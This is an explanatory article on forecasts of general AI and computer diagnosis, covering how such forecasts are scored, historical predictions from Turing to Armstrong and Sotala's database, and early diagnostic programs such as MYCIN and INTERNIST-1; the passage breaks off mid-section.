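# Forecasts of general AI and of automated medical diagnosis, and how accurate they have been

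## What does an AI timeline forecast claim, and how can it be scored?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated ability or have a stated effect. AI researchers, doctors, investors and company heads have published such forecasts since the 1950s, some as a single date and some as a probability for each of several dates. Many concern general AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Others concern one skilled task, such as diagnosing disease. Diagnosis offers many forecasts to check, especially in radiology (the reading of X-rays and other scans), where some of the predicted dates have passed.

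A forecast that other people can check has four parts: an event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are the written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. An invented example is "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2030 a program will match the average radiologist's error rate on 1,000 chest X-rays new to it." Its resolution criteria are incomplete because it doesn't specify who picks the X-rays or who decides the correct readings. The probability shows how confident the forecaster is, and the date makes it possible for the forecast to fail. In AI forecasts, most problems come from how the event is defined.

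### Vague events

In September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". Neither man gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and researchers have no generally accepted test. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

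Suppose someone predicted in 2015 that AGI would exist by 2025. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that AGI was already here, would presumably mark the forecast correct. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, would mark it wrong, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less data than today's systems need. Both would be judging in good faith, and waiting longer wouldn't settle their disagreement.

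Forecasters have tried several ways to make claims about general AI easier to score. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, used an adversarial Turing test in which judges try in good faith to identify the machine, which has to pass against a top-5% human who can consult experts. Others rely on a person's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which the question about AGI by 2030 depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that it exists.

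All of these rules make the answer clear by changing the question somewhat. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) criticizes clear-cut tournament questions in general for leaving out the messiness of real situations. For AGI, the change may also bias forecasts toward earlier dates. Prediction platforms need concrete criteria, which narrow the target and make it easier to reach, so Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, expect the platforms' dates to be earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

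### Capability, deployment and employment

The forecast "AI will replace X-ray readers by 2030" is hard to score because it doesn't define "replace". Suppose that in 2030 a program reads X-rays as well as a specialist in a controlled test, one hospital in ten uses it, and no X-ray reader has lost a job to it. The forecast would be correct if "replace" meant matching specialists in a test, but wrong if it meant eliminating their jobs.

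It depends on which of three claims the forecaster was making. As a capability forecast, about what AI can do under stated test conditions, it was true. As a deployment forecast, about what people use AI for in ordinary practice, it was partly true, and how far depends on whether one hospital in ten counts. As an employment forecast, about how many people still get paid to do the work, it was false. A forecaster who never said which one was meant can pick the flattering reading afterwards, and a critic can pick the damning one. (The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists joined a claim about capability to advice about training people for the job.)

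Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction for AGI between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. In their example, an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The lag between these stages varies, so the date of one can't be reliably calculated from the date of another. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, although that figure measures use rather than effects on jobs.

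### AGI, HLMI and FAOL

Two more terms come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The group meant both as capability forecasts, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

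On these wordings, a world with HLMI should have FAOL too, or be close to it. Yet Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of FAOL only by 2116. They don't know why. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made full automation look further off. Some may also have read FAOL as requiring adoption, despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues make that mistake in a review that language models largely drafted, describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

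The meaning of HLMI also varies between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which HLMI stood for human-level machine intelligence. Machines would meet that definition by outperforming the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is a much lower bar than outperforming everyone at every task.

Definitions of AGI vary just as widely. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute has used one that requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. HLMI, by contrast, includes physical work and must be cheaper than human labour. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a looser standard, a system as good as most experts at most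 intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" there. Comparing forecast dates as if they all referred to the same event therefore mixes disagreement about AI with differences in definition.

### Median years and conditional forecasts

The usual one-number summary of a timeline is its median year, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. To get a median year from many respondents, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each person, fitted a smooth rising curve (a gamma cumulative distribution) to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. The survey's median year is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

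A median doesn't show how spread out a forecast is. The curve that reaches 50% in 2047 reaches 10% in 2027, so the respondents, taken together, thought HLMI was unlikely within about four years but likely enough to take seriously.

Some medians also rest on an assumption. These are conditional forecasts, and they are easy to misquote. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, on the demanding definition above, would exist before 2100. The experts then gave dates on the assumption that it does, and the median was 2050. It would be wrong to conclude that they see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The 50% applies only within the 80% of cases where AGI comes this century:

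chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same multiplication turns the panel's conditional 25% by 2039 into 20%, and its conditional 75% by 2065 into 60%. To find the unconditional median, look for the year in which the conditional figure reaches 62.5%, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. That year lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (All this is approximate, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.)

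The resolution criteria also require more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists, so the forecast is about opinion as well as machines. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its account of the panel's early results, after presenting answers to a question of this type as if they were plain probabilities of the event.

### Calibration and the Brier score

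Calibration and the Brier score are two standard ways to grade probabilities once outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they called 70% likely should occur. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

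Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. Three of the ten events happen.

Ana says 30% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the events occurred. Her score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21.

Ben gives four of the events a 90% chance, and three happen. He gives the other six a 10% chance, and none happen. His calibration is worse than Ana's, because his 90% events happened only 75% of the time and his 10% events never did. But his score is (3 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09, less than half of hers.

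Ben scores better because he could distinguish the events that were likely to occur from those that weren't. This skill is called resolution (unrelated to resolution criteria), and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists it with calibration as one of the two key components of the Brier score. The score can be split exactly. Both forecasters start from 0.21, which reflects only that three events in ten occurred. Ben's imperfect calibration adds 0.015 and his resolution subtracts 0.135, so his score is 0.21 + 0.015 − 0.135 = 0.09. Both adjustments are zero for Ana, so her score stays at 0.21. Squaring the errors penalizes overconfidence heavily, and Ben's one confident miss accounts for nine-tenths of his total squared error.

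Real data on calibration can be hard to interpret. In a survey about AI progress during 2025, participants could add ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the right answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that 87% of the ranges contained the right answer for a software-engineering benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems), but only 58% did for the combined revenue of three AI companies. The 58% figure is some evidence of overconfidence, but less than it would be if the ranges had covered many separate outcomes, because a single surprising year for revenue made many of them miss at once.

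### Why one missed median proves little

A forecaster whose median year for an event is 2025 thinks it is as likely to happen after 2025 as by the end of that year. If 2025 passes without the event, the outcome is one she gave a 50% chance.

The miss does carry some information. Suppose a second forecaster had given the event only a 5% chance by 2025, and so gave the actual outcome a 95% chance, compared with the first forecaster's 50%. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the second by about two to one, which is too weak to refute the first. A run of misses would be stronger evidence. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave median dates for ten independent events, the chance that all ten dates would pass before the events happened is 1 in 1,024. But AI forecasts are seldom independent, and one slow decade for the field can make them all miss.

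A forecast that an event will happen by 2050 can be scored early only if the event happens. Otherwise, scoring has to wait until 2050, and then the forecast supplies a single data point. Forecasts for earlier dates help a little. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, the forecast will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but that will be almost no evidence of how accurate the survey's forecast for 2047 is.

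### Substitutes for waiting

The most natural substitute is to score the same people on shorter-range questions. So far, people with different long-range views have scored about equally well. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, a mix of subject experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments). When 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on those 38 with their beliefs about long-run risks and found correlations close to zero. Those beliefs were about catastrophe, not AI dates, but Epoch AI reports a similar result for dates. Among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well on benchmark questions, and the small difference was well within chance.

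A plausible reason is that two people can agree that benchmark scores will climb fast and still disagree about whether high scores mean that HLMI is near. Short-range questions test how fast scores climb, so they do little to settle that disagreement.

Forecasters can also be judged by how they revise their forecasts. If a forecaster expects to move her date earlier next year, she should move it now, so the direction of her future changes should be unpredictable. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that she was giving something too little weight. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individuals, because a group's average can shift just because different people answer. It reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the same problem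 with group averages in one comparison by using only the 264 panellists who had answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026.

The last substitute is consistency between answers, which can be checked without waiting. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability and others, chosen at random, for the probability of HLMI by a given year. Both sets of answers describe the same probability curve, but the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. At least one of those numbers must be a poor guide to when HLMI will come. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Such a check can expose a problem decades before the forecasts can be scored, but passing it is weaker evidence, because a set of dates can be consistent and still all be wrong.

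## What was predicted about general AI before 2016, and what came of it?

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the first dated forecasts about machine intelligence, and one of the easiest to check (Turing, 1950). He described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

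Turing backed this with a rough calculation. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and thought that only a very small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking, so a billion (10⁹) seemed enough for the game. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that pace every day for fifty years would write

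60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion digits

provided they threw nothing away. Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested programming a machine to resemble a child's mind and then teaching it. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment.

By 2000, no program had clearly met Turing's standard of fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes. Programs built on large language models have since met it, so his forecast came true more than twenty years late. But it was not a forecast of general AI, because a machine can meet that standard without being able to do most human work.

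In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people and two months for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They listed several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and thought the group could make "a significant advance" on at least one. That is a more modest prediction than AGI or something near it within a few months, which is how Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has described it. The prediction is hard to score because the proposal doesn't define a significant advance. John McCarthy, its first author, was disappointed. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, McCarthy recalled fifty years later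 that AI had proved harder than the group thought.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh what he and his colleague Allen Newell expected within ten years. The published speech, Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, contains four predictions:

1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
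2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

Their evidence was a few working programs and the speed of recent research. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces passages in which Simon mentions a program that proved mathematical theorems, one that learned to tell the letter A from an O, one that played fair checkers and several that played rudimentary chess. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

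The deadline for all four predictions was November 1967. The chess prediction came true about thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, though his title was not at stake. Simon and Newell were right that a digital computer could do it, but it took four times as long as they predicted. Part of the delay was due to hardware. Turing and the Dartmouth group had both expected programming to be the main obstacle, but Deep Blue ran on far more powerful machines than anyone had in 1957.

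The predictions about the theorem and the music are harder to assess. Simon said that a competent judge already found the compositions of the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, "aesthetically interesting", so the third prediction could have come true almost at once or decades later, depending on the critic's standards. Whether a theorem is "important" is also a matter of judgment, although no program had produced a plausible candidate by 1967. The fourth prediction seems to have failed, since most psychological theories have never taken the form that Simon described. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech.

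Simon also said that machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds, but he gave no date beyond "in a visible future". In 1960 he was more specific, writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". (Many writers date the line to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book.) Muehlhauser thinks that people who quote it exaggerate its boldness. He doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and providing some face-to-face services.

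That context matters for what Simon believed about employment, but his forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980 was still false. Even if machines were better at everything, people would have a comparative advantage in the work where machines outperformed them least. Simon's forecast required less than HLMI, because he didn't say that machines would do the work better or more cheaply.

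### Minsky and Good

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would lie beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved. The 1967 forecast failed. If a generation is thirty years, its deadline was 1997, when a computer could beat Kasparov at chess but none could hold an ordinary conversation.

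Minsky may not have made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach, writing in *Life* magazine about the Stanford robot Shakey, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw the article, and in a later interview called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the piece, complained that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser, who collected this evidence, can't establish what Minsky expected in 1970. No such machine existed by 1978, when the eight years ended, but it would be unfair to count the forecast against Minsky.

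The forecasts of I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former cryptologist, are a better test because he kept publishing dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build such a machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. He reasoned that the hard part would be matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine equal to Newton and ask it to design a better one.

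In 1965 Good called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist by the end of the century. His central estimate in 1962 had been 1978, but by 1970 it was 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates have passed without such a machine.

### Forecasts from computing power

Published forecasts of general AI became rare after this. In the main collection, Muehlhauser found only three by individuals for the years 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the human brain's computing power and extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when machines would match it.

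The inventor Ray Kurzweil later described the same trend as part of a larger one, running from biological evolution through technology to computing. He has repeatedly predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test, a version of the imitation game, by 2029. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It will be a few years before either forecast can be proved wrong.

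*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes between grind and insight. Grind is progress that comes from more money and work, such as faster chips, and people predict it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when one will come. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecaster who argues that AI will exist by a certain year because computers will match the brain's speed by then has to show that no new insights are needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters leave this step out.

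### What the sceptics got right and wrong

Minsky's optimism met resistance at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, he offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long, objecting that Minsky could not lose a bet with no deadline.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, was also cautious. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single part had a simple job. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from heuristic programs, which search for solutions by rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular in that time from simulated networks of nerve cells. He was roughly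 right about neural networks, which became the basis of modern AI long after those twenty years were up. His guess about a new type of machine looks wrong, because neural networks run on conventional digital computers, although the networks themselves fit his description rather well.

The best-known sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 1965. He argued that work on games, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had in each case succeeded quickly at first and then stagnated. He thought people rely on abilities that step-by-step programs lack, such as tolerating ambiguity and sensing which part of a problem deserves attention.

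Most of Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s AI methods held up. A US advisory committee reported in 1966 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. By the mid-1970s, many AI researchers had found that their techniques worked only on carefully simplified problems. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but after reading Dreyfus's report he found its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He concedes that he was reading with fifty years of hindsight.

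Dreyfus was wrong when his claims went beyond the AI methods of his day. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser notes, he meant a computer programmed in the style of the day. Taken literally, these claims were wrong, since digital computers now translate and recognize images well. Chess is evidence against him even if his claims are read as covering only the methods of his day. Dreyfus had contrasted human players, who focus on a promising area of the board, with programs that count out moves one by one and soon face too many possibilities. Deep Blue won largely by counting out moves much faster than those programs did.

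An earlier critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, did worse. In a 1961 book he argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have any. Muehlhauser found little argument in the book for the second claim.

### Michie's survey

Simon, Minsky and Good are famous partly because their forecasts were striking, so they may be poor guides to what their colleagues thought. The best evidence on that is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which the British researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said between twenty and fifty, and 42% said more than fifty. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

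The first group was wrong by 1992. The second group's deadline passed in 2022, when general AI didn't exist on most definitions. The largest group has been right so far. None of the groups' forecasts can be given a Brier score, because the poll doesn't seem to have asked how confident respondents were. The poll also appears to have offered only five answers, based on the results reproduced in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, so anyone who expected general AI in thirty-five years would have had to round up or down.

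Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years given in almost all later surveys. She counts 63 respondents in the poll and only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of AI forecasts. The poll is therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI researchers have said every year since Dartmouth that general AI is twenty years away. It is weaker evidence about the 1950s, because by 1972 the respondents had seen fifteen years of slow progress.

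People who volunteer a forecast also tend to name earlier dates than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares seven later surveys and interview series with public statements from similar groups. About half of the seven gave later dates than the statements did, typically by about a decade, and the rest roughly agreed with the statements.

### The database of 95 predictions

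Armstrong and Sotala made the first large attempt to study forecasts of general AI as a group. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong converted each into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer if the entry was a survey. When someone had predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. These choices can make similar predictions look very different. "Within 100 years" and "in about 100 years" may mean much the same thing, but if the first is treated as a range, its midpoint is fifty years earlier than the second date.

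The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). A popular explanation for this cluster is that such a date is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster among experts weak evidence that they prefer that range, which seems right, as about two-thirds of the predictions lie outside it.

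"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is most quoted for its finding that expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical, and that both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions.

### The spreadsheet error

That comparison was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Eight columns described how people had reached their predictions, and one of these, "expert authority", had exactly 62 entries. This column seems to have marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgment, whether the forecaster's own or someone else's. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Marcus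 Hutter, an AI theorist, was classed as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert.

Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, and said it was found because the data had been published. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. The first two columns of figures below are his. The last column comes from AI Impacts' edited version of the data, which drops duplicates and surveys. It gives the median year from which forecasters' statements implied that AI was more likely than not to exist.

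| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups no longer look alike, but they are very small. Armstrong's percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so "50% of others" is probably four predictions. If those sizes are right, seven of the 13 AGI researchers chose 10 to 25 years, compared with six of the 22 other AI researchers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

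Even a real difference between groups' forecasts wouldn't show which group knows more. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that one group may have better information, or that people may enter a field because they are already optimistic about it. The second explanation is plausible for AGI researchers, who chose to work on a goal that many of their colleagues considered remote.

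In every group but the last, Armstrong still sees a tendency to predict that general AI is 10 to 25 years away. Among AI researchers outside AGI, the tendency looks slight by eye, since nearly as many of them chose dates more than 75 years away.

Sotala argues that the broader case against expert forecasts also holds, because it had other support. Experts disagree by decades, so most of them must be badly wrong. Many of the dates they predicted have already passed. Psychologists find that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who forecasts when general AI will arrive may never find out. These are good reasons for wide error bars, but they don't show whether experts do better or worse than other people, which the faulty comparison seemed to show.

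The edited data also show the early optimism. AI Impacts found that the six earliest predictions in the dataset all expected AI sooner than the median prediction, which was thirty years ahead. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Otherwise, predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away.

### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

According to a popular theory, the Maes-Garreau law, forecasters predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

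AI Impacts tested the theory another way, by measuring the correlation between forecasters' ages and how far away they put AI. If the theory were true, a forecaster aged 30 would put AI about forty years further away than one aged 70, so the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, practically zero. A few predictions set centuries ahead could hide a real pattern in such a small dataset, so this result is less convincing than the count of 12 in 55, but neither test supports the theory.

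## What was promised for diagnosis by computer before deep learning?

In the late 1950s, doctors and engineers began to predict that computers would diagnose disease. Most of their programs applied facts and rules that people had written down, or statistics from past patients. They had little in common with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples and became the main method of image recognition only after 2012. Several of the early programs did well in initial tests but did not go on to improve patients' care.

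*Digital Futures Past* (Greene and Lea, 2019) describes how doctors from Cornell and Mount Sinai Hospital, working with IBM engineers, adapted a British physician's slide rule that used cardboard strips to show which diseases fitted a patient's symptoms. The team moved the information onto punch cards and then used an IBM 704 computer. In 1959 one member, the blood specialist B. J. Davis, told an IBM symposium that computers could diagnose from "raw data" instead of textbooks. The 704 had sorted the symptoms and signs of blood disease into clusters that largely matched the diseases in textbooks. The team expected later machines to revise their own tables of disease as new cases came in, perhaps more accurately than doctors could. The same year Keeve Brodman, a psychiatrist who led another Cornell team, wrote that interpreting symptoms could be "so completely defined that it can be carried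 out by a machine".

By 1969 the first team had conceded that the most it could promise from machine learning was a procedure for diagnosing blood diseases that matched existing textbooks. Blood diseases are relatively easy for a computer to diagnose, because doctors can lay out much of the diagnosis as a logical tree. Several members of the team were still working on these diseases when *HEME* (Engle, Flehinger and colleagues, 1976) described another computer aid for diagnosing them.

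Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer at RCA, also worked with the Cornell team. He co-wrote *Digital Computer as Aid to Differential Diagnosis* (Lipkin, Engle and colleagues, 1961), which argued that medical information was growing too fast for doctors to keep up. In *Electronics and Health Care* (Zworykin, 1962), he imagined visiting a family doctor in 2012. A central diagnostic computer and an electronic record of the patient's whole life would give the doctor time to attend to the patient as a person. Zworykin denied wanting to replace doctors with a "cold, hard, calculating machine".

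Lee Lusted, a radar engineer turned radiologist, wrote his own imaginary letter from 2012 for the same journal. In the letter, according to *The Other 2012 Prophecy* (November, 2012), electronic diagnosis systems had helped the few doctors available in countries such as India. Lusted also expected people to have most of their check-ups at home by 2000, on equipment connected to a local medical centre. He then headed the US National Institutes of Health's first effort to computerize biology and medicine, which let him steer public money towards what he had predicted.

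Michael Ackerman of the US National Library of Medicine checked Zworykin's forecast for 2012 twelve years early. Ackerman (2000), in *Electronics and Health Care Revisited*, found that surgeons' new imaging tools closely resembled the prediction. The lifelong record was still a goal, because hospitals could store everything but couldn't easily retrieve what they needed. Diagnostic programs existed, but doctors used them as aids, and most doctors barely had time to make a considered diagnosis, let alone look after the whole patient. Ackerman blamed the politics of the medical community for the programs' minor role, but the tests described below suggest that their limited accuracy was also a reason. Electronic records have since replaced paper in American health care, but no central diagnostic computer had arrived by 2012.

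### Schwartz's forecast for 2000

William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, wrote in *Medicine and the Computer* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, December 1970) that he expected computing to have its main effects by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". He expected this change by 2000. He cited programs that read electrocardiograms, took medical histories and evaluated disorders of the blood's acidity.

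Others were already disappointed. Octo Barnett, who helped to run a large computer project at Massachusetts General Hospital, had complained in 1968 of an "awesome gap between the hopes or claims and the realities". His hospital's systems broke down under the strain of patient care, and doctors sometimes couldn't open the electronic records for hours.

Schwartz's wording makes the forecast hard to score. "Largely replacing" is a strict standard, but one narrow task could be enough to satisfy "in some cases". Computer reading of electrocardiograms might qualify. Greene and Lea count it among the greatest successes of 1960s diagnostic computing, and say it has become so ordinary that people no longer think of it as computer diagnosis.

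### MYCIN

Researchers soon turned to copying how experienced doctors reason. Edward Shortliffe developed MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules. A typical rule was roughly that if the organism is rod-shaped, doesn't hold the Gram stain and comes from a patient with weakened defences, there is some evidence (0.6) that it is *Pseudomonas*.

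MYCIN worked backwards. It started from the goal of recommending treatment, found the rules that could settle the matter, and then looked for other rules that could establish their conditions. When no rule could supply a fact, it asked the doctor. Each conclusion carried a certainty between −1 and 1. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive certainties *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as

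a + b × (1 − a)

so rules worth 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. It accepted a conclusion when the combined figure passed a threshold.

Victor Yu and colleagues published the best-known test of MYCIN in 1979. For ten difficult cases of meningitis, they compared MYCIN's treatment plans with those of five Stanford specialists in infectious disease and three less senior people, and with the treatment the patients had actually received. Eight outside specialists judged every plan without knowing where it came from. They found MYCIN's plans acceptable in 65% of their judgments, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for a medical student.

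MYCIN performed comparably to the specialists on ten cases of one disease. Its lead over the best specialist was two judgments out of 80, too small to show that it was better. The test mainly measured prescribing, and the only standard was the judges' opinions. Those evidently differed, since no one's plans satisfied the judges much more than 60% of the time. The Stanford group never put MYCIN into routine use.

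### INTERNIST-1

INTERNIST-1 had a much broader scope. Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician at the University of Pittsburgh, wanted a program for all of internal medicine. He built it with the computer scientist Harry Pople and with Randolph Miller, who joined as a medical student. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 possible findings, which had taken 15 person-years to compile.

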